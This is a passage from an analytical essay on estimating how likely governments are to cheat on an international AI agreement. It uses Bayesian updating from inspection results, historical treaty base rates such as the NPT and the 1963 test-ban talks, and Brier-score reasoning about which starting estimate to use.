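Research on detection still helps an analyst who has a prior, because it shows how much a clean inspection should lower that prior. If an analyst starts at 25 per cent, and inspectors would find 80 per cent of covert projects and never raise a false alarm, finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 and lowers the probability to 6 per cent. If inspectors would find only 20 per cent of covert projects, the probability falls only to 21 per cent.

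*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a rational violator will try to get past whichever check is least likely to catch it, so the whole system is only about as good as its weakest part. Suppose three checks would catch a violator 90, 80 and 30 per cent of the time. If the checks were independent, a violator who had to pass all three would almost certainly be caught, but one who had to pass only the third would have a 70 per cent chance of escaping. In that second case, a clean report would lower a 25 per cent starting probability of a violation only to 19 per cent.

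The number of inspections a government wants should therefore depend on how likely it thinks cheating is. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws lessons for AI from the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Suppose that each inspection had an independent 20 per cent chance of exposing a violator. A government that initially put the chance of cheating at 25 per cent would lower its estimate to about 15 per cent after three clean inspections, and to 6 or 7 per cent after seven. A government that started at 5 per cent would have a lower estimate than that without any inspections.

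People disagree about whether the great powers would try to cheat on an AI agreement. If both governments were frightened enough of AI to sign, perhaps neither would want a secret project. But each might still gain an advantage from a model slightly more powerful than the agreement allows, even if both would be worse off if everyone built one. Past treaties offer some support for both views. Many NPT members never wanted nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after promising to end it.

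### The case against using history

It would be reasonable not to use any of these rates for AI. A nuclear weapon has one use, while AI has many, from translation to drug design, and private companies own most of the computers it runs on. AI also changes much faster. An NPT member that began enriching uranium in secret usually had years of work ahead, but a state that already has a large cluster could start a forbidden training run within days. Kaplow found that the causes of nuclear proliferation shifted over time, so a rate from the Cold War may not fit nuclear weapons today, let alone AI.

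Using the wrong rate can also be worse than using none. If the true rate is r and a forecaster always answers q, the expected Brier score is

r(1 − r) + (q − r)²

The first part is the score of a forecaster who knows the true rate, and the second is the penalty for forecasting a different rate. If the true rate is 70 per cent, an analyst who always says 5 per cent scores 0.63. An analyst who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25, which is far better.

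An analyst who rejects the historical base rate still needs a starting estimate, and in practice often uses even odds or a hunch based on how hostile the state seems. Neither has a good record. In 1957–58, American analysts who judged nuclear intentions largely by ability did much worse than they would have by using the base rate.

Some forecasters combine historical rates with their own judgement about AI. In one workshop, six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy considered whether governments or private firms had developed past inventions such as the computer and the atomic bomb. They then gave, on average, a 34 per cent chance that a project led by the US government would build the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold. Such a project would break no rule today, so the figure is not an estimate of cheating, but the workshop shows that history can inform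 a forecast about AI without determining it.

Under the Brier formula, a borrowed rate scores better than a forecast of 50 per cent whenever it is closer to the true rate. A starting figure of 25 per cent for breaking an AI limit is therefore an improvement if the true rate is below 37.5 per cent. The broad treaty rates are all below that, as is the 35 per cent rate for NPT members with an enrichment or reprocessing plant. The 25 per cent figure would be a mistake if great powers treated a limit on AI as they treated the bomb before there was a treaty.
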